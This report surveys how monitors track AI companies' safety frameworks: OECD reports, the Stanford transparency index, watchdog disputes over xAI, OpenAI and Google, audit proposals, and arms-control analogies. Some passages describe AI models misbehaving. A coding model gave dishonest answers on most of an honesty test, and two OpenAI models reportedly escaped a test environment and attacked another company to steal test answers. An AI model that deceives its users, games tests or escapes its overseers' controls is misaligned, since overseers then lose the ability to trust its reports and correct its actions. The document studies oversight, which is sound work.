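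More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version. The OECD's list (2026) includes Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The OECD asked for reports by September 1 so that it could include them in its next analysis.

By November 30, the OECD had published 35 reports for 2026. They came from about 20 of the 55 pledgers that can be matched by name, one more that is probably Google, and 14 organisations that were not on the list of pledgers, including Anthropic. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again, if Google is one of them. Ten of the new reports came from France, which had none before, probably because France held the G7 presidency and promoted the scheme.

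It is hard to tell who met the September target, because the OECD published 31 of the reports on the same day, October 2. The other four appeared in November and cover the fourth quarter, so they almost certainly came in after the target date. They are from By My Side Labs in South Korea, SUHUL in the United States, Cognisant in Japan and Odysai in France, none of which is a leading developer of AI models.

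Among the leading developers, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI have filed for 2026. Amazon and Mistral pledged to report but had not filed for 2026 by the end of November. Amazon's only report dates from October 31, 2025, so the company has not met the OECD's requirement that participants report at least every twelve months. Meta and xAI have never filed.

### A report that names no risk

In *Unmitigated?* (October 2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues pointed out that the new version doesn't require companies to state which AI risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk. A company could therefore describe its whole process for managing risk without naming any risks.

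A company can tick the reporting form's box for capability thresholds without specifying a danger, since the dangers listed beside it are only examples. The required question about unreasonable risk lets a company without formal thresholds describe its decision process instead. The same question includes an optional request for examples of situations in which the company's systems could pose an intolerable risk.

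Saeri and colleagues found evidence that companies often leave this information out when they can. They searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 32 of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk. Seventy-one of the top 100 described some kind of safeguard but rarely linked it to a specific risk. The researchers point to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a better model. Under this standard, an organisation lists every control and justifies including or excluding it.

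The criticism is more serious for companies that use the leading developers' models than for the developers themselves, whose safety frameworks already name the dangers they track. A bank, for example, could describe its committees and training courses at length without mentioning that a chatbot might help someone defraud its customers.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have published an index that scores the transparency of companies that build foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many uses. Companies can earn one point on each of 100 indicators, which cover how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. The index is much broader than a review of safety frameworks, but it is useful here because the researchers changed how they collected evidence over its three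 editions.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the evidence | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public material | Original 100 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | Original 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, and researchers wrote the other six | Revised 100 | 40 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the top scores in the index's first edition ranged from 47 to 54 and the lowest was 12. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to report on each indicator themselves, and the average score rose by 21 points in about six months.

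Much of the rise in scores came from the new method, in which companies submitted reports. The researchers didn't change the indicators until 2025, so a change in their difficulty can't explain it. The Stanford team reported that companies had supplied previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Publishing this information in the reports increased transparency, but it doesn't show that companies had become more open on their own initiative. The 2024 edition also covered only companies that had agreed to take part.

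The average then fell to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which concludes that the earlier progress has "deteriorated". Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the average as 41. Companies may have become less open, but two changes to the scoring would have lowered the average even if they had not. The researchers added indicators on subjects such as data acquisition and made several existing ones harder to meet. They also scored companies that had not sent a report.

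Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer as companies that sent reports. The researchers wrote reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* gives two examples of large falls in scores. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, but it submitted a report in 2024 and not in 2025, so some of its fall may come from the missing report. Meta fell from 60 to 31 although it submitted a report both times, so its fall must come from the harder 2025 indicators, less disclosure, or both. Rescoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would help separate these two causes.

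Companies that don't submit a report don't automatically get zero. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* draws on Anthropic's own publications instead. For example, it quotes the Claude 4 system card on how the company acquires training data, and awards the point. This is fairer than leaving Anthropic out or failing it, although the company might have been able to provide more information.

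### What silence can mean

Companies that answer one questionnaire often ignore another. The table shows what eight developers had done by the end of November 2026.

| | Hiroshima report, 2025 | Hiroshima report, 2026 | Report for the Stanford index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not scored |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
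| Amazon | Yes | No, but pledged | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No, but pledged | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

Meta is not on the OECD's list, but it sent Stanford a report and answered the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, so a general refusal to answer questions can't explain its absence. Anthropic has filed twice with the OECD but did not write a report for Stanford, so Stanford wrote one about it. A reader who checked only one of these sources would misjudge at least one of the two companies.

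The OECD accepts reports only from organisations in countries that belong to certain groups or have adhered to its recommendation on AI. When Bogen and colleagues published their study, this rule excluded organisations in 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates. G42 has a safety framework but is based there, so readers can't infer from its absence whether it is willing to report. Chinese developers also appear to be ineligible.

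Other organisations may not know about the questionnaire, may think it isn't meant for them or may lack the staff to fill it in. The OECD estimates that completing it takes three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can gather the information. Several Japanese companies told Ema and colleagues that explaining the process to other departments and coordinating with them was a significant challenge.

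None of these excuses fits Meta or Mistral. Both were among the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework, so they knew about it and its purpose. Fewer than half of the 17 had filed by the time of the Brookings study, though the group also included bodies that don't develop advanced models, such as SaferAI. It is fair to conclude that Meta chose not to report. Mistral's pledge suggests that it may only be late. The missing reports don't show that either company lacks safeguards, and Meta has published a safety framework.

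Monitors also can't treat a company's silence as agreement. Saeri and colleagues emailed companies to invite corrections to the list of documents the team had collected. Of the 173 companies the email reached, 16 (about 9%) replied. The other 157 may have been satisfied with the list, but it seems more likely that most of them ignored the email or that the right person never saw it.

Missing reports also affect any claim about the industry as a whole. When the OECD writes that "most organisations" do something, it means most of those that volunteered. These volunteers may be more careful than the rest, or just better at publicity. Bogen and colleagues found that some smaller firms used their reports partly to promote themselves.

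A monitor can show how much the missing reports matter by calculating the lowest and highest possible figures. If *m* of *n* companies reply and *k* of those report a certain practice, the share of all *n* that would report it is at least *k*/*n*, if none of the companies that didn't reply would, and at most (*k* + *n* − *m*)/*n*, if all of them would. For example, if five of eight developers reply and three of those report using independent testers, the share among all eight is between 38% and 75%. A headline figure of 60%, based only on the companies that replied, would omit that range.

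The range will be narrower if the monitor looks for the missing answers in frameworks and system cards, as Stanford's researchers do. For each company that still has no answer, the digest should record whether the company was eligible, whether anyone asked it directly, and whether it refused, promised a report or never replied. Amazon's entry would then read "reported in October 2025, pledged a new report in May 2026, none published by November 30". This would be more informative than leaving the entry blank and fairer than giving the company a zero.

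## Tracking whether companies follow their frameworks

Catalogues, scores and questionnaires record what companies promise or report about themselves. Case tracking uses only public documents to check whether a company kept a particular promise. The tracker picks a commitment with a known date and a model release it covers, then compares the commitment with what the company published about that release. If the two don't match, the tracker asks the company to explain, then publishes the comparison and the answer.

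The hardest step is usually showing that the commitment covers the release. OpenAI, Google and xAI have each faced a complaint that they had not met a commitment, and each replied that its commitment required nothing more for that model.

### The trackers and their upkeep

The Midas Project is a non-profit watchdog founded in early 2024, and most of the people in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. One of its two trackers, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, checks the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments against five components of their promise. In February 2025, just after the deadline for publishing frameworks, the Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component". The phrase could mean that a company kept none of the promise or that it missed at least one component. Only the second reading fits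 Meta, which had published a framework about two weeks earlier. A count of companies that fell short therefore groups Meta with companies that had published nothing.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, mentions the tracker. The tracker may not have changed much since. In March 2026, the Midas Project's home page still listed it with the words "The deadline has now arrived", so it is safer to use it as a record of early 2025.

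The second tracker, Watchtower, logs changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. It was active more recently than the first. In spring 2026, Gallagher referred readers to it for full analyses of several disputes from that February.

AI Lab Watch, a one-person project by Zach Stein-Perlman, rates companies on what they do about safety, which is a broader task than checking individual commitments. Lists of such sites still included it in mid-2025, but it is unclear whether anyone has updated it since.

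Small projects like these can lapse when one person leaves. They also can't show how often companies comply with their frameworks, because they log changes and violations but not compliant releases, which a campaigning group has little reason to write up.

### xAI's honesty threshold

In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear condition for release, a 50% limit on dishonest answers in the MASK test. One week later, according to Gallagher, it released the coding model Grok Code Fast 1, which gave dishonest answers on 71.9% of the test. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

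This defence has some merit, because people mostly use such a model to write software rather than to learn facts. But a coding agent also tells its user whether it ran the tests and whether they passed, and it often works with little supervision. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater with coding agents.

The framework's wording makes this case about as clear as wording can, since 71.9% is well above the limit. Internal records could still show whether xAI had decided in writing, before the release, that coding models were exempt. Such a decision would make the exemption look less like an excuse, though readers of the public framework still couldn't have known about it. xAI released the model before California's SB 53 took effect, so the law did not yet require the company to follow its own framework.

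xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher gives its "honesty rate" as 49% and calls this just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49% is the rate of dishonest answers. The slip is small, but it reverses the meaning of the number, and a tracker that accuses a company on the strength of one figure should print the company's own wording next to it.

### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

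OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, another programming model, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

The dispute is about what "High" requires. The framework has a table with a row for each capability level in each area of danger, and columns for the risk and the safeguards. In the row for High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. A misaligned model is one that works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. But according to the risk column, such a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction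 with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only if a model has both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", said it had always intended this meaning, and promised to clarify the wording. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts.

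The two sides largely agree about what OpenAI had in place. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the system reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. OpenAI concedes in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the internal document meant to show that protections are sufficient.

Other parts of the framework help to decide between the two readings. OpenAI lists several arguments that could show that a misaligned model is under control, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. There would be little reason to list this as a way of meeting the requirement if a lack of autonomy already exempted a model from it. OpenAI could have written a Safeguards Report arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. It would then have needed good evidence, and OpenAI admits in the system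 card that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy.

A second table gives OpenAI's reading some support. According to this table, long-range autonomy may call for a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High or Critical in any tracked category, so someone at OpenAI could reasonably have thought that autonomy was the trigger. But the table also has a purpose under the critics' reading, because it extends the requirement to biology and AI self-improvement, where the main table doesn't mention misalignment safeguards.

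In April 2025, before the disputed release, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind. Gallagher reports that two later commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also found the text unambiguous. On balance the wording favours the critics, although OpenAI's lawyers could use the phrase in the risk column to argue otherwise.

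Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to judge how autonomous the model was, and its system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that this performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular, and failed two of the hardest scenarios in OpenAI's simulation.

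OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. A cautious company would have assumed the model had both abilities unless it could rule them out, especially without a robust test for long-range autonomy.

Evidence from inside OpenAI could settle whether the company really read the requirement this way before February 2026. Drafts of the framework might show this. So might the records of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safeguards, whose decisions and reasoning OpenAI promises to document. A reviewer would also want to know how many people and automated systems inside OpenAI were using the model, because the requirement covers only "large-scale" use and the framework doesn't define the term. This evidence would help show whether OpenAI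 misread its own rule, wrote it badly or decided to ignore it.

California's attorney general could demand such evidence, but the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked. OpenAI told her it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

### What happened after the dispute

The argument returned in July 2026, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reportedly worked on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that OpenAI could no longer argue that its models lacked autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

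The incident shows why the disputed safeguards matter, since they are meant to catch a model acting against its developers' wishes inside the company. But it involved later models, so it doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right in February.

It also raised the question of whether the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI's pause commitment applies. Several experts thought they had. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this, but promised to publish a technical report after a review. Johnston thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, but conceded that the wording left room for dispute. One version of the threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and outsiders could not tell how severe the flaws in this attack were.

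On August 7, OpenAI paused internal work on a different model, Astra, which it was still developing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. By then the company had also put its largest planned training run of one type on hold and built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model.

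A tracker should record this pause as well as the complaint. OpenAI appears to have stopped work when its framework required it to, or slightly before. But outsiders know about the pause only because OpenAI announced it, and they can't check which work stopped or for how long.

### Google's Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any such evaluations.

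A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google added that it had run "additional safety evaluations" and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out one week after the Deep Think update, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one.

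The inference is plausible but unproven. A mode that spends more computation on each answer can raise scores without a new underlying model, though more than 50 points would be a lot to gain this way. The improvement was surely material for reasoning puzzles, but the framework is about severe risks, and a company could argue that a puzzle score is weak evidence about those.

The passage that Gallagher quotes requires Google to run evaluations, and Google says it did. The complaint is that nobody outside the company saw the results. The passage doesn't promise that Google will publish them, so it doesn't settle whether Google broke its commitments.

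Two internal records would probably settle whether Google's account is accurate: the log of which model answered Deep Think users on February 12, and the additional evaluations with their dates. Tests that Google finished before the launch would support its account, but tests it ran after the first question would not. If the log showed a new model, Google may also have owed the public a transparency report under SB 53 on the day of release.

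### Promises that a tracker can't catch being broken

All three complaints began with a test score, risk level or performance claim that the company itself had published. If OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High, the Midas Project would have had no case, and OpenAI would have had to justify the rating only internally.

Companies have a reason to rate their models' capabilities low. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said that its old pause commitment created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Outsiders would find that difficult to judge, and a tracker that relies on companies' own ratings will tend to catch breaches by the companies that rate their models honestly.

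A company can also avoid violating its framework by changing the rule first, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment. Monitors can record such a change, but they can't count it as a breach.

### Scoring sixteen companies on an older promise

Case tracking examines a few releases in depth. Wang, Huang and colleagues took a broader approach in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a paper presented at the AIES conference in 2025. They checked eight commitments, which the White House began obtaining from AI companies in July 2023, across all sixteen companies that had signed by July 2024.

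The commitments include testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images and audio. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 indicators and scored each company 1 or 0 on each, giving 480 scores in total. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, recording a source and a quotation for each, and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%). The whole team then discussed the rest.

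OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest at 13%. The average was about 53%. The six companies that were members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time had the six highest scores. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September.

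The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual company scores it describes fit the lower figure.

The 17% is a minimum, because a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it publicly gets the same score as one that leaves them exposed. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything to the public. The real rate of compliance could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, and companies have a good reason to say little about how they protect their weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed each of the three practices they looked for, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

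Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, several of them because they make no image or audio models and so had nothing to label. Among the eight companies that make such models, the average was 84%. All sixteen companies also got a point for having a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a government consortium.

The study is best read as a measure of how much companies disclose about keeping their promises. It has an advantage over Watchtower because it records compliance as well as failure. But a score of zero is much weaker evidence than the 71.9% in the xAI case, where the result contradicts the company's promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments say what would count as proof, and that companies report publicly on what they have done, for example six months after signing.

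### What a reviewer with access could settle

OpenAI and Google have, or should have, the evidence missing in their cases. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that companies let outside parties examine such evidence in compliance reviews. Anthropic and G42 had already promised such reviews when the paper came out.

The proposal lists many possible reviewers, from accounting and law firms to organisations that test models, and then sketches three versions of a review:

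| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that tests models | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts and similar material | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence from daily operations and technical systems |
| Method | Compare the company with the framework as written | Turn the framework into a short list of checks | Turn it into a full list of checks |
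| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What selected parties learn | Nothing more | A summary report | Detailed results |
| Effect of a failure | No delay to any work | Some work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Some work waits until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | No schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

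The minimalist review would have resolved none of the three cases, because the reviewer would have seen little more than the Midas Project did, and the public would have learned only that a review took place. To resolve the GPT-5.3-Codex case, a reviewer would need at least the internal reports and interviews that the middle version includes. The question about Deep Think depends on technical records, which only the comprehensive version includes.

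Turning the framework into a list of checks may help more than access does. Someone would have to write down, before a release, whether High cybersecurity capability alone triggers the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI and its reviewer might still choose the lenient reading, but they would have to settle the ambiguity before the company published the system card.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because people work more carefully when they know an audit is coming. Some staff may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers, although others may censor themselves. The evidence for this comes from other industries.

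Companies' main objection is likely to be security, since a reviewer who sees how a company protects its models could leak or misuse the information. Homewood and colleagues give the example of an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. They suggest logging every file that a reviewer opens, keeping sensitive documents in supervised rooms and giving each reviewer access only to what the task requires. Reviews may also cost too much for smaller developers. METR staff helped write the paper, which names METR as a possible reviewer.

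### How much an audit can prove

Two audits can reach the same verdict on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence a verdict deserves.

At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mostly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including models that it uses only internally. The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, which would require giving auditors more access to confidential information. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

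An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Audits today can find honest mistakes and careless breaches, and they make lying harder, but a company determined to mislead its auditor might succeed.

These audits would judge a company against the law and good industry practice as well as its own framework, which partly answers an objection from Gallagher. She points out that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the thinner of its two frameworks would probably pass the company, because it designed that document to be easy to comply with. In financial auditing, by contrast, companies don't write the accounting rules that their auditors apply.

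Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. In the Deep Think case, an auditor could have correctly approved the product in January, but the approval would no longer have been valid by mid-February if Google had replaced the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose combining periodic reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

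Auditors who depend on a company's fees may be lenient with it, so the paper calls for public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, works on AI auditing and would benefit from more demand for it, but the proposals would make it harder for weak auditors to operate, which counts in the proposals' favour.

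### The auditors promised to the White House

Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had promised the United States government that they would hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. As of December 5, the deadline had not passed.

The commitment is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have their auditors, so they may have to choose an auditor before they know the standards it will apply.

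In January, a tracker could record whom each company hired as its auditor, whether the contract covers the company's own safety framework, which internal records the auditor may see, and whether the public will get a report. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract without answering any of these questions.

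## How independent groups digest the reports of states

In the late 1990s, about 25 years before the first AI safety framework, campaigners against landmines began comparing the reports that governments submit under a treaty. Other groups now do the same for arms exports and climate pledges. None of these groups can force a government to answer, so they have had to decide how to treat late reports, confidential reports and governments that send nothing.

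### The Arms Trade Treaty Monitor

The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in 2014 and sets common standards for the international trade in conventional weapons. Each of its 118 members must file an initial report on its system of arms controls and, by May 31 each year, a report on the weapons it exported and imported in the previous calendar year. A government can publish this annual report or share it only with the other members. It may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, according to the Stimson Center's *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*.

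The Arms Trade Treaty Monitor, a civil-society project, publishes an annual analysis of the public reports. It includes a profile of each country that reports publicly, covering good practices and room for improvement. Control Arms (2026), which runs the project, calls it independent but also campaigns for more countries to join the treaty and comply with it.

The twelfth edition came out in August 2026. Project lead Andrea Edoardo Varisco and research associate Alexandra Marksteiner presented it to journalists, and the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026) is a transcript of the event. By the project's cut-off date, 77 members (68% of those that owed a report) had reported on their 2024 trade. The project considers the reports of 26 members (23%) "meaningfully transparent", the lowest share since the treaty took effect and down from almost half for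 2015.

A report must meet five criteria to get that label. It must be public, separate the figures by type of weapon, and name the countries that bought or supplied the weapons. It must also give the number of items or their value, and make clear whether the figures cover transfers the government authorised or transfers that took place, since the authorised figures are sometimes higher.

The 23% therefore combines several kinds of failure. Marksteiner said that close to a third of the governments that report keep their reports confidential, which allows a rough breakdown:

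| What the government did for 2024 | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Filed nothing by the cut-off date | 36 | 32% |
| Filed a report that only other members can read | about 25 | 22% |
| Published a report that failed at least one of the other tests | about 26 | 23% |
| Published a report that passed all five tests | 26 | 23% |

About half of the governments that publish a report pass, a much better result than the headline figure. The other half could improve by adding detail, while the governments in the first two rows would have to start reporting or publish the reports they now keep secret.

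### Late, private and incomplete reports

The Monitor waits a year before it judges reports because it usually has only 40 or 50 of them soon after the May deadline, too few for a good analysis. The 2026 volume therefore assesses trade from 2024 and gives only a preliminary count for 2025. Seventy members had reported by the launch, or 61% of those that owed a report. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, gave the same share on behalf of the treaty's secretariat.

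Each year the project also raises its figures for earlier years if more reports have come in. This makes the record more complete but makes the latest year look worse than it is, because governments have had less time to submit their reports. The reporting rate fell from 87% for 2015 to 68% for 2024. Marksteiner cautioned that the Monitor had received more reports by this year's cut-off than by last year's. The treaty has also gained members, while the number of reports has stayed in the high 70s.

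The Monitor's researchers know that private reports exist but can't read them. The map in the 2026 edition uses the same dark grey for governments that sent nothing and for those, such as China and Brazil, that reported privately. At the launch, a reporter for a Spanish news agency took the grey to mean that China and Brazil had not reported, and Marksteiner had to correct her. A map of AI companies would need a separate colour for frameworks that only officials can read.

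The project's definition of compliance is also open to dispute. Marksteiner counted a government as fully compliant only if its report was on time and public, although she had just explained that governments may choose to keep reports private. Under the treaty, reports "shall be made available, and distributed to States Parties", which can be read as requiring publication or only as requiring circulation among governments. A monitor that applies a stricter rule than the text clearly contains should say so next to the compliance figure.

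Requiring a report to pass all five tests can hide progress on some of them. In a statement to the treaty's annual conference that week, Control Arms (2026) welcomed a rise since the previous year in the number of governments that separated their figures by weapon type and distinguished authorised from actual transfers. Marksteiner told journalists that reporting was becoming less detailed on average. Both statements can be true if more governments failed the remaining tests, but someone who heard only one would be misled. Publishing a separate pass rate for each test would avoid this.

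Control Arms also offers governments advice on how to report, and the Monitor then assesses their reports. SaferAI had a similar conflict of interest when it scored G42's framework after helping to write it. The risk is smaller for the Monitor because its tests are mostly factual. For example, anyone can check whether a government named its trading partners, even if an adviser persuaded it to.

### Asking governments why they didn't report

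The Stimson Center, an American think tank, has studied the same reports for more than a decade. It found that by August 1, 2025, 48 of the 113 governments that should have filed at least one annual report (42%) had never filed one or still owed one. For *Understanding ATT Reporting Challenges* (2025), it sent a questionnaire to governments that had not reported.

They sorted the obstacles into four groups: poor understanding of the treaty's requirements, a lack of staff and money, problems within the bureaucracy, and political or security concerns. Many of the difficulties resulted from a lack of resources. The obstacles differed from country to country, and governments usually knew what theirs were.

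Only the last group resembles a refusal, so help is probably a better response to many of the missing reports than public criticism. But the evidence comes from the governments themselves, and a government that wants to hide its arms sales would rather blame a staff shortage than admit that.

The Stimson Center's yearly review also separates kinds of reports that a simple count would combine. It covers private reports, withheld information, the formats and templates governments use, their definitions of weapons categories, and "nil" reports, in which a government declares that it has no transfers to report. A missing report leaves it unclear whether the government had any transfers. A digest of AI disclosures needs to distinguish similarly between a company that says none of its models reached a threshold and one that doesn't mention the threshold.

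A template makes reports easier to compare only if governments fill it in the same way. Some combine their exports to all customers into a single total, Varisco said, so readers can't tell how many weapons went to any one country.

### The Landmine Monitor

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. The Mine Ban Treaty opened for signature in December 1997, and in June 1998 the campaign created the Landmine Monitor to check whether governments were keeping their promises. The campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the 27th annual edition, calls the project the treaty's "de facto monitoring regime" but says it is not a formal inspection system.

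An editorial team of twelve wrote the 2025 edition. Five worked on policy, six on the effects of mines and one on funding. More than a dozen researchers contributed material on over 30 countries, with help from the campaign's local members. The team researched the volume from January to October, and it came out in December.

Nine governments, the Holy See and private donors fund the Monitor. All the government donors except the United States belonged to the treaty, so they help to fund a project that checks on them. The American money pays only for research on subjects such as casualties, clearance and aid to victims, not for the chapter on who uses, makes and sells mines. That chapter of the 2025 edition covers the transfer of American mines to Ukraine, which the United States decided on in late 2024. It was the first transfer between states that the Monitor had conclusively documented since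 it began publishing in 1999. The Monitor's donors evidently did not stop it from reporting something embarrassing to one of them.

### Checking official figures against other evidence

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must report to the United Nations by April 30 each year. The Landmine Monitor takes much of its data from these reports, and sometimes it can find a problem just by comparing two of them. The treaty lets governments keep a minimum number of mines for training people to find and clear them. Sri Lanka reported keeping 7,339 mines for 2023 and using 2,304 in 2024. That should have left 5,035, but it reported 6,121, which is 1,086 more. The Monitor prints the figures and suggests that Sri Lanka may have acquired more mines without reporting it.

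Other checks need evidence outside the official reports. Iran, which has not joined the treaty, claims it stopped exporting mines in 1997. Between 2002 and 2004, the Monitor learned that clearance teams in Afghanistan were destroying many hundreds of Iranian mines date-stamped 1999 and 2000. In August 2025, its researchers found that the export centre of Iran's defence ministry was advertising two types of mine.

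Researchers also write to governments directly. South Korea, another country outside the treaty, has answered a questionnaire and emails, and a local organisation has filed official information requests there. In 2014 China told the Monitor that it had "less than" five million mines, where the Monitor had previously estimated 110 million. The Monitor now uses China's figure but warns that outsiders don't know how China counted. A container that scatters many small mines might count as one mine or as all the mines inside it.

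When a government stops reporting, the Monitor prints the country's last known figure, the year of that figure and "N/R", for "not reported". Six of the 24 countries that keep more than 1,000 mines for training have this entry for 2024. Djibouti's figure is from 2004. Five of the six figures date from 2011 or earlier, and together they make up 12,304 of the 96,709 mines in the table's total, or about 13%. Because each figure has a date, readers can work this out and decide how far to trust the total.

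The 2025 edition also shows that a monitor can lose access to reports when it depends on someone else's archive. The United Nations' online database of reports developed technical problems in September 2025. Reports for 2024 became unavailable, and the Monitor could not properly update its section on which governments had filed them.

### Who reviews the reviewers

A committee reviews everything the Landmine Monitor publishes. It consists of representatives of five non-governmental organisations, the leaders of the editorial team and senior staff of the campaign. Its members know the subject well but are not outsiders. Two of the five organisations, Human Rights Watch and Humanity & Inclusion, helped to found the campaign. Mark Hiznay, one of the Human Rights Watch representatives, is also on the team that writes about policy, so he reviews work he contributed to.

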